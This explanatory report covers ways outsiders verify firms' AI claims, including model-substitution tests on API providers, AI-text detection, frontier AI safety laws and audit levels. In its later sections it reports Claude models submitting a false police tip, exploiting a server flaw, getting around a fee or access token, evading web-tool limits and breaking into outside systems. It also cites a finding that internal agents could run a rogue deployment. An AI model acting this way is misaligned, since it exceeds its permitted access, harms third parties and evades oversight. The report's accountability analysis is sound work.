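A loss gives someone a strong reason to check. An insurer facing a $1 million claim will pay for an investigation it would never have paid for when selling the policy. A court can also order a firm to hand over its records. The investigation can be quick. Travelers sued ICS about three months after the policy began, and California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash.

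Most of the delay comes from waiting for a loss. If a firm that gave a false answer has a 5% chance each year of a loss that would expose it, the chance of exposure within five years is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Most firms in this position would renew their policy several times without anyone noticing the false answer.

This route works best for false claims about human review, since the investigator can start from the output that caused the loss. It can also reveal honest mistakes, which a tip usually can't, because the investigator examines the system and doesn't need anyone at the firm to already know the truth.

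Investigating after harm occurs works badly for false answers that cause no visible harm. A supplier that trains its model on a clinic's data may never cause the clinic a noticeable loss, and rejected job applicants often don't know that software scored them. An insurer that has found one material false answer has little reason to check the rest of the form, so even a thorough investigation may leave others undiscovered.

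A change of management can have a similar effect. Dyck and colleagues found that the vast majority of frauds that companies exposed themselves came to light around a change of managers, or an economic or financial crisis that required major restructuring. New managers have less reason to defend a statement they didn't sign. An insurer or customer could therefore repeat its questions whenever the firm changes its chief executive or owner.

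### Comparing a firm's documents

Suppose a lender tells its insurer in March that AI does not influence decisions about customers, then tells investors in May that "our AI approves loans in seconds". An insurer that reads both statements can ask about the discrepancy without waiting for a whistleblower or a loss.

Misreporting is hard to catch mainly because few people see both of the documents that conflict. Insurance applications and due-diligence forms are private, so an insurer can compare its client's answers with the client's website and public filings, but not with what the client told a customer. Regulators can demand more of these documents and share what they learn, as agencies did after the Cruise crash.

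There don't seem to be good figures on how long contradictions in firms' statements about AI go unnoticed. The nearest equivalent in the ACFE survey is account reconciliation, in which staff compare two sets of financial records. Frauds found this way had lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months for those found through tips. But hardly anyone compares statements about AI on a regular schedule, as firms do with their accounts.

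Public documents also contain less to compare than their length suggests. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) searched 33,064 filings from companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2017 and 2025, and analysed 26,279 passages about AI. Karasan counted a passage as "operational" only if it identified who in the company used AI, which technology they used and what for, and explicitly described current use or completed implementation. An outsider could most easily compare these passages with another document.

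Operational passages fell from 25.76% of AI passages in 2017–2022 to 13.45% in 2023–2025. The number of operational passages per filing still rose 3.3-fold, but AI passages of all kinds rose 6.3-fold. Investors therefore have more specific statements to compare, but have to find them among much more general discussion. The keyword search found usable AI passages in only 1,630 of 4,175 annual reports, though Karasan notes that this doesn't mean the other companies had no AI.

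Language models could make the search much cheaper. Karasan used a small model to classify the passages, then corrected the totals using 1,000 passages that a person had checked. An insurer with thousands of clients could use a similar method to find the few whose filings seem to contradict their applications. An underwriter would still have to read those filings, since a model will sometimes misclassify a plan as a system already in use.

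A contradiction doesn't show which statement is false, and sometimes both are true. The lender may have bought its system in April, or its insurance form may have used a narrower definition of AI. A firm that gives the same false answer everywhere is a worse problem, because its statements won't contradict each other. This can happen when a firm pastes its answers from a single template or when its staff all believe the same mistake.

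### Testing which model a service runs

A customer can run an outside test at any time, without relying on suspicion or luck. One such test, which researchers have studied in particular detail, checks whether an online service runs the model it advertises or secretly uses a cheaper one.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a hidden instruction to say they were Llama, a model made by Meta, and the models generally did. Checking whether a service's answers are identical to those from a known copy of the model doesn't work either. Models normally choose their words partly at random, and even with that randomness turned off, the online services' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

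A customer can instead compare two whole sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early version of this test. The customer needs a trusted copy of the model, such as one running on its own computers from files the developer has published. It then follows four steps:

1. Send the same 20 to 25 prompts to the service and the trusted copy, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each.
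2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character.
3. Work out the average number of matches for pairs of trusted answers, for pairs of service answers, and for mixed pairs.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.

If both sources run the same model with the same settings, the result should be close to zero, because a service answer should resemble a trusted answer about as much as two trusted answers resemble each other. Suppose the averages are 12 matches for trusted pairs, 14 for service pairs and 9 for mixed pairs. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9), or 8. To check whether chance could explain this, the customer pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the result, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits produce a result of 8 or more, the two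 sources probably differ.

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the change. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

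A difference doesn't prove that a provider lied. Quantization is a common way to cut costs, and a customer whose contract names only the product may have no right to the full-precision version. But some services differed from Meta's version more than an entirely different model would have, so their customers have good reason to ask for an explanation.

### How many prompts are enough?

If a provider diverts only some requests to the cheaper model, the customer's chance of noticing depends on the number of prompts. Let q be the share of requests it diverts, d the chance that the customer recognises an answer from the cheaper model, and n the number of test prompts. Each prompt then has a chance of qd of exposing the provider. If the prompts are independent and there are no false alarms, the chance of at least one detection is:

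1 − (1 − qd)^n

If the provider diverts 5% of requests and the customer recognises half of the diverted answers, each prompt has a 2.5% chance of exposing the diversion. With 100 prompts, the customer has about a 92% chance of catching the provider (1 − 0.975^100). If the provider diverts only 1% of requests, the customer needs about 600 prompts for a 95% chance.

Real tests do much worse than this, mostly because of false alarms. Suppose 1% of honest answers look as if they came from another model. A customer who accuses the provider after a single suspicious answer would accuse 63% of honest providers in a test of 100 prompts. To avoid this, the customer has to wait for several suspicious answers.

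Small substitutions are much harder to catch if the customer needs several recognised answers before making an accusation. With 200 prompts, the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one recognised answer. The chance of at least eight is about 13%, ignoring any honest answers that happen to look suspicious.

Cai and colleagues tested the comparison method on partial substitution. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized (compressed) copy of the model, the test flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. Software trained to recognise a model's style also did no better than guessing, with about 50% accuracy at telling the original model from its quantized version. In earlier work, such software was about 98% accurate at telling completely different models apart.

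*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, describes a method meant to avoid false alarms caused by differences in honest providers' settings. The customer uses a trusted copy of the model to measure how surprising each answer is. An honest provider's settings tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look very unusual, and flags the provider only if there are more of them than any of 16 to 19 honest settings would normally produce.

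The method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 ordinary honest services. Keeping the rate this low required good knowledge of what honest providers do. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repeated words, one version of the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits. Even the full method flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions to the model in at least 79% of audits.

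Its success at catching substitution varied enormously. These results are for one advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B, with the providers' normal settings:

| What the provider secretly used | Caught: 5% of requests diverted, 100 prompts | Caught: 10% diverted, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another developer | 73% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 40% | 99% |
| The previous release, from an outside provider | 13% | 69% |
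| The previous release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% |

Across the 16 combinations of models and settings tested, the median chance of catching a 5% substitution with 100 prompts was about 31%, a third of what the formula gives under its convenient assumptions. The formula is still useful for planning if the customer treats its result as a best case.

The last row of the table is a particular problem for customers who ask which version a supplier runs. A supplier that still runs the previous release gives a false answer if it names the new one, and this mistake may be more common than deliberate fraud. The two releases can be so similar that the test can't tell them apart. The customer may then lose little in quality, but the difference could still matter if, for example, the customer's own safety tests covered only the new release.

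### Closed models and resellers

Many customers can't run a trusted copy of the model they use because its developer doesn't publish the files, but they can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. Across 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions that the researchers considered economically relevant, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. This is promising, but a test with a 10% false-alarm rate could still produce 16 clean results fairly easily.

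Some resellers seem to sell one model and supply another. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services used across 187 research papers. They tested three of the services on eight models each, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed a check meant to identify the model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

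These resellers are a poor guide to established suppliers, since most of the 17 were run by individuals who didn't disclose their identities. But a note-taking company could buy from such a reseller to save money, and its customers would see only the company's name.

An ordinary quality check might not reveal that a reseller has switched models. One reseller's version of GPT-4o mini appeared to be a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen scored 43% and the real GPT-4o mini scored 45%, so a customer who tested only those questions would probably not have noticed the switch. On competition mathematics, Qwen scored 3% and GPT-4o mini scored 14%.

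Zhang and colleagues tested their checks on six services they built, three of them honest. The identification check missed 5% of substitutions and flagged honest services as dishonest 3% of the time. The comparison method from *Model Equality Testing* missed about 19% of substitutions and flagged honest services about 5% of the time.

Even these fairly low error rates can produce many false accusations. If 10 of 1,000 services cheat, the identification check would catch 9 or 10 of them but also accuse about 30 of the 990 honest services, so roughly three-quarters of the accused would be innocent. A failed test is therefore a reason for a customer to demand the provider's logs, but not yet a reason to end the contract.

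A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends well-known test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. A customer can make the test harder to recognise by using its own everyday prompts and spreading them over several weeks. Repeating the test also matters because a pass is weak evidence of which model the provider will use next month.

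Providers that want to prove their honesty can help customers check their claims. Some report log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. Cai and colleagues found these much more revealing than text, but few providers release them in full. *DiFR* (2025) discusses checks in which the provider and customer share the number that starts the model's random choices, so the customer can compare individual answers with the output of its own copy of the model. Special hardware can also provide evidence of which model is running. All of these methods need the provider's cooperation, so they are more useful for confirming true claims than for catching false ones.

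### Can outsiders tell who wrote a document with AI?

A firm might tell its insurer that it doesn't use generative AI to produce content, but publish press releases that a chatbot wrote. Statistical analysis can estimate how common this is across many firms, but it is much less useful for showing that a particular firm did it.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. By the end of the period, they attributed to language models about 24% of the text in releases distributed through Newswire and about 16% in those distributed through PRNewswire. They also attributed just under 10% of the text in small firms' job postings to language models.

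One method treats a collection of documents as a mixture of human and AI text and estimates the proportions from how often different words appear. As a simplified example with one word, suppose people use "pivotal" in 4 out of 1,000 sentences and language models use it in 20. If it appears in 7.2 per 1,000 sentences in a large collection, about 20% of the sentences probably came from a model, because 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2. The real method uses many words, which makes the estimate far more reliable.

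A single press release of 30 sentences would contain the word about 0.2 times on average, so a reader could learn almost nothing from finding it once or not at all. Checking for more words helps, but one firm's documents may still be too few, and its writers may simply like the word.

Researchers can check group estimates against older text. In press releases from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the method attributed 2–3% of the text to AI, and nearly all of that must have been a mistake. Correcting for this error is much harder for a single firm that has changed its writers or products since then. The estimates stopped rising in late 2023, but Liang and colleagues can't tell whether AI use had levelled off or newer models had become harder to detect.

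Commercial detectors try to judge individual documents. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one detector found AI-generated text in 105 of 32,516 financial analyst reports from 2023 and 2024, or about 0.3%. The researchers' priority was to avoid flagging human writing, so they accepted that the detector would miss some AI-assisted reports. The figure could mean that analysts rarely used AI, or that they edited what it wrote. Detectors become much less accurate once someone edits the text, according to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025).

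*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) recommends treating a detector's score as "a noisy measurement" instead of a label. That seems right for insurers too. If half of a client's press releases get high scores, the insurer has reason to ask who writes them. It shouldn't refuse a claim because of those scores, especially since an outside public relations agency may have used a chatbot without telling the client.

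### What no outside test can see

All of these tests need something that comes out of the firm, such as a chatbot's reply or a press release. Much of a firm's AI use leaves nothing like that. If a manager pastes job applications into a chatbot and then writes the rejection letters by hand, an applicant can't tell from the letter that a chatbot was used. An outsider also can't list the AI tools that a bank's staff use to check for fraud or plan their shifts.

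A correct reply looks the same whether an employee read it carefully, clicked "approve" without looking or never saw it. Response time can occasionally discredit a company's claim that a person reads every reply before it goes out. If a 300-word answer arrives two seconds after the question, the claim is almost certainly false. But a ten-minute wait doesn't prove that anyone read the reply, because software can delay sending it.

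Misreporting about data handling is even harder to catch. A customer could put an invented name in its files and later ask the supplier's model about it. If the model's answers include details that appeared only in those files, the supplier has probably trained on them or kept them somewhere the model can reach. If they don't, the customer has learned very little, since models don't reliably repeat everything in their training data. The supplier could also have kept the files for a future model, or passed them to another company, without changing any answer the customer sees.

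## What frontier developers publish and file

Outsiders can't test a model that only its developer's staff can use. Frontier developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and evaluate other models, and some of those models are not yet on sale. This internal deployment may be the riskiest use, because a new model can work close to the developer's own code and computers for months before any customer tries it. It may also have fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company ran some of its cybersecurity tests on models without the cyber safeguards that its released models have.

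A clinic that doubts its software supplier can ask to see the supplier's contract with the developer. The developer is the last company in that chain, and because it trained the model, keeps the logs and runs most of the tests, few outside records could contradict its claims.

The developer often writes the standard as well. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a document stating which dangers the company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The new American laws mostly require developers to publish and follow such a framework. The laws don't set the limits themselves.

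### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

- publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
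- publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do something like help build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

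New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the law's final wording and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Large developers must also register with the state's financial regulator, giving their names, addresses, owners and contacts but no information about their models. The regulator can add reporting requirements by rule, and this power could matter more than anything in the current text.

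The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also takes effect on 1 January 2027, although some duties start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither of the other two states requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

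The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a risk report on each model powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California, where developers disclose to the public. A regulator can get details that a developer would redact from a public document, but more people can spot errors in a document that is public.

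| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and code | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public, from 2028 | To the AI Office | Statement |
| Risks of each released model | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary | Report to the AI Office | Statement, sometimes with outside test results |
| Risks of internal use | Confidential summary | Confidential summary | Confidential summary | No separate filing | Statement |
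| Serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Statement about an event that others may have recorded |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No | Evidence |
| Regulator's own tests of the model | No | No | No | The Commission can demand access | Evidence, if the Commission uses the power |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | |

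The American fines are tiny relative to the largest developers' revenue. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, while 3% of its revenue would be $300 million.

All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. This is fair to a developer that made an honest mistake, but it also means that a developer can't be punished for ignorance under most of the rules unless its ignorance was unreasonable.

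### What the Illinois audit adds

Illinois law requires the developer to give its auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under that law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid note-taking. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result, though the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

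The auditor's report must describe the audit method, any material deviations from the law's requirements, and the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the same version to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact trade secrets and security details, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees them.

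The auditor also decides only whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework. If the developer commits in its framework to two days of testing before each release and then tests for two days, it passes on that point even if adequate testing would have taken two months.

### Internal deployment under these laws

All three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer could therefore use a new model internally for six months without publishing any report about it.

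The confidential summaries fill part of this gap, but they cover only "any assessment" of internal risk that the developer has made, so a developer that made none in a quarter has nothing to summarise. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer must follow that framework. But if the framework promises only one assessment a year, the state could receive no summary for nine months.

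All three states exempt reports on internal use from their public records laws. This is sensible because a detailed account of how a model could evade monitoring might help someone exploit the weakness. But it also means that only a few government offices can compare what the developer told the state with what it told investors.

European law has a different gap. The AI Act's model rules apply when a developer puts a model on the market, and they exclude models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. When a signatory releases a model, its report to the AI Office should describe how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. This is the most direct request for information about internal use in any of the four regimes, but the developer may have used the model for months before it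 reports.

Employees could report problems sooner. California and Illinois protect staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and large developers there must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. California also lets them sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An engineer who only uses the model may fall outside these protections and would then have to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

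### Scoring the frameworks

Fining a developer for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. If a developer commits to pausing training when a model passes a certain test, an auditor can check whether it did. But a developer that says only that it "may consider" a pause can hardly break that promise. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which may discourage the vaguest promises. California's law lacks that wording.

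Many frameworks were vague before these laws took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

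The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. But most companies could score much higher using commitments that already exist, since a company that copied the best one on every criterion would have scored 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

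Anyone can dispute these scores, because the raters published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 judgments. But they scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or the company kept it. A developer that promised an independent risk officer and never hired one would get the same credit as one that made the promise and kept it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team led by Stanford researchers, has the same limitation but covers more subjects, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. For the 2025 edition, the researchers checked whether 13 developers disclosed each of 100 items. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had added items and scored some companies for the first time, so the drop doesn't mean every developer became more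 secretive. A developer earns the point for computing power by publishing a figure, which the researchers usually can't check.

### "Claude wrote over 90% of our code"

Developers also publish figures that no AI law requires. According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This is one of the few precise public claims about a developer's internal deployment.

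The percentage depends on what counts as a contribution. Suppose an engineer writes a 20-line change to a billing system and Claude writes 980 lines of tests for it. Claude has written 98% of the lines but only one of the two pieces of work. The engineer may also have rewritten some of Claude's lines before submitting them, or told Claude exactly what to write.

Another figure in the filing allows a rough check of the "over 90%" claim. Anthropic reported that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. At that rate, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute over 4,500. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of them, the engineer would still be writing over 450 lines a day by hand, more than four times as many as before. That seems unlikely, especially as Anthropic describes its engineers as increasingly directing and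 reviewing the work. If they write as much by hand as they did in 2024, Claude's share is about 98%. So either Claude's share is well above 90%, or the two figures count code differently.

Anthropic, or an auditor with access to its code repository, could check how much of the code Claude wrote. The repository should record each change, but they would also need a record of which lines came from Claude, because finished code doesn't show who wrote it. Customers and shareholders don't have that access, so they can't check the count themselves.

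Anthropic has reason to be careful with the 90% figure, because investors can sue if it is false and material, but an error of a few points would probably matter little to them. For safety, it would be more useful to know how much of the code a person reads before it runs, which the 90% figure doesn't show. An engineer who can carefully read 300 lines an hour would need 15 hours to read 4,500. Perhaps other copies of Claude do much of the reviewing, or engineers check only the important parts.

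### "Claude led 26% of our research"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

It is harder to judge who "led" a piece of work than who "wrote" it. If a researcher picks the question, Claude designs and runs the experiments, and the researcher decides what the results mean, a rater could reasonably say that either one led. The rating also depends on how the rater weighs a week-long project against a ten-minute fix.

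Raters also make mistakes, and a model used as a rater might overstate AI's share of the work. Suppose Claude led 20% of tasks and the rater was right 90% of the time about both Claude's tasks and people's. Out of every 100 tasks, the rater would correctly credit Claude with 18 of its 20 and wrongly credit it with 8 of the other 80, so Claude's measured share would be 26%.

The February figure makes this error unlikely. If the rater wrongly credited Claude with 10% of people's work, the February figure would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing, but it was under 1%. Unless Anthropic changed its method or the work became much harder to classify by August, false credit can't explain most of the increase. The definition of "led" is therefore a bigger uncertainty than the rater's accuracy.

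Outsiders could check this figure fairly easily if Anthropic let them. Two people could each rate the same random sample of 200 tasks against a written definition, without seeing the model's ratings. The margin of sampling error would be about six percentage points either way, which is easily small enough to distinguish 26% from 10%. How often the two people disagreed would also show how clear the definition is.

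The consequences are less clear if the 26% is wrong. The state laws ban false statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and a claim about who leads research may concern neither. A regulator might still use the figure to judge how quickly AI is speeding up its own development. An underestimate could lead the regulator to wait too long, while an overestimate could make a developer look further ahead than it is.

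### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on the form and submitted it.

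Anthropic told Philadelphia police on 7 October that Claude had submitted a false homicide tip, CBS News (2026) reported. Two days later, the company published an account of this and similar behavior. The police had been unaware of the tip for 81 days. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Officials called the delay of over two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

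A record of the event therefore existed outside Anthropic's control from the first day, but only Anthropic's logs could show that an AI had written it. If the company had kept quiet, the tip would probably have stayed in the spam folder.

The three state AI laws do not seem to have required Anthropic's disclosure. Under all three, a critical safety incident must involve a death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A false tip that nobody read meets none of these conditions. The reporting deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to believe it happened. A developer that searches its logs once a year could therefore report an incident eleven months after it happened and still meet a 72-hour deadline.

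Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident, in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a fee or access token to reach data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

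The company judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Each organisation can check its own case, as the Philadelphia police did, but other outsiders can't check the company's overall judgment or tell whether the list is complete.

Even a developer that wants to disclose every incident can miss some. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The missed set contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in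 September.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other cases as serious. This search was far more thorough than the original, although its second stage relied on Claude to recognise misbehavior by Claude. This is only one case, but an error came to light before METR had read the transcripts, because Anthropic expected an outside reader.

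### The five test questions

| Test question | What a developer publishes or files | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| AI in decisions about people | Usually little, as the safety laws focus on catastrophes | Hiring and staff records |
| Model and version | The release date of each public model, but often nothing about internal ones | Internal usage logs |
| Human review of each output | A description of oversight in the framework | Review records for a sample of code changes |
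| Training on customer data | Privacy terms, and a public summary of training data under the EU AI Act | The training files |
| Incident in the past year | Voluntary accounts, and confidential reports of the gravest cases | Transcripts, and the records of whoever was affected |

A frontier developer may disclose no more than any other employer about how it uses AI to make decisions about people. It could describe its model's biological risks in great detail without mentioning that it uses the model to screen job applicants.

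The developer, unlike the clinic's suppliers, can use its own records to answer whether it trained on customer data. An auditor with access to the training files could search them for an invented name that the clinic had planted in its records. This would give much stronger evidence than asking the finished model about the name. The auditors in Illinois won't have to do this, because the law they audit against concerns catastrophic risk, not customers' privacy.

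## Assessors with inside access to frontier developers

Even an auditor with access to a developer's training files has to trust the developer to hand over all of them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much an auditor has to take on trust.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Time and access | Taken on trust | Example of a conclusion | Feasible? |
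|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | No sign in three weeks of tests that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Yes, and pilots exist |
| AAL-2 | Months; some access to the model's internal workings, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | By mid-2026, with investment |
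| AAL-3 | Years; full access to every model, and the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Uncertain; early 2027 at best |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to an agreed limit, even if it was trying to cheat | No; late 2027 at best |

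The feasibility estimates date from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels assume that heavy investment starts soon.

Suppose a developer says it tests every new model for hacking skills before its staff start using it. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy and tests the model the developer provides. At AAL-2, the auditor also picks several past models, checks the dates in their test logs, and asks staff what happened when a deadline was close. This would probably catch a developer that often skips the test, but not one that leaves a model off the list it gives the auditor. An AAL-3 auditor can compare that list with records of all the developer's computing power, and an AAL-4 auditor also checks whether anyone has falsified those records.

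Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They want auditors to examine the whole company because a developer has many models at once, and an auditor who assesses the flagship product correctly can still miss a riskier model that only staff use.

### What the developers prefer

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, leaves more of these choices to the developer. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own work, for example by repeating a test whose result was close to a danger threshold. They can test the model with their own methods. They can supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons, although in that role they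 act more as consultants than as checkers.

In the Forum's account, the developer decides when to bring assessors in and how much to show them. The Forum recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It describes its members' practices rather than proposing a standard, and it leaves out audits of whole companies, so the two documents don't conflict on every point.

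The Forum warns that a detailed description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. Brundage and colleagues agree that such details need protection, but would control auditors' access to them rather than withhold them. Auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored laptops, and different auditors could examine different parts of the company. Companies already do something similar in takeovers, when a separate "clean team" reads the confidential files. Software that protects both the developer's model and the assessor's tests is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

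The Forum is concerned about cost because repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For any developer large enough to fall under the main duties in the new state laws, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The shortage of qualified assessors, which the Forum also mentions, is harder to solve.

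Developers also release models quickly, so a slow audit may finish after the company has replaced the model. The Forum proposes letting developers bring in assessors when their tests will be most informative. Brundage and colleagues would review things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, add a review after each release or serious incident, and monitor the parts that change fastest automatically. A developer could reasonably object that a permanent monitoring connection is a security risk.

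The Forum's approach may be adequate for a developer that wants to find its own mistakes, but it works less well for outsiders who doubt the developer. Suppose a company uses ten models internally and one has a serious fault. An auditor who picks three at random has a 30% chance of including the faulty one, but the chance may be zero if the company knows about the fault and picks the three itself.

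Both sides have a stake in how much auditing takes place. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more of it. The Forum's members would have to open their files to auditors.

### What METR has been allowed to see

In May 2026, METR published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An assessor with this material can judge whether a company's argument follows from its evidence, but can't easily find evidence that the company left out. METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated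 one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed.

METR conducted a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week period. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

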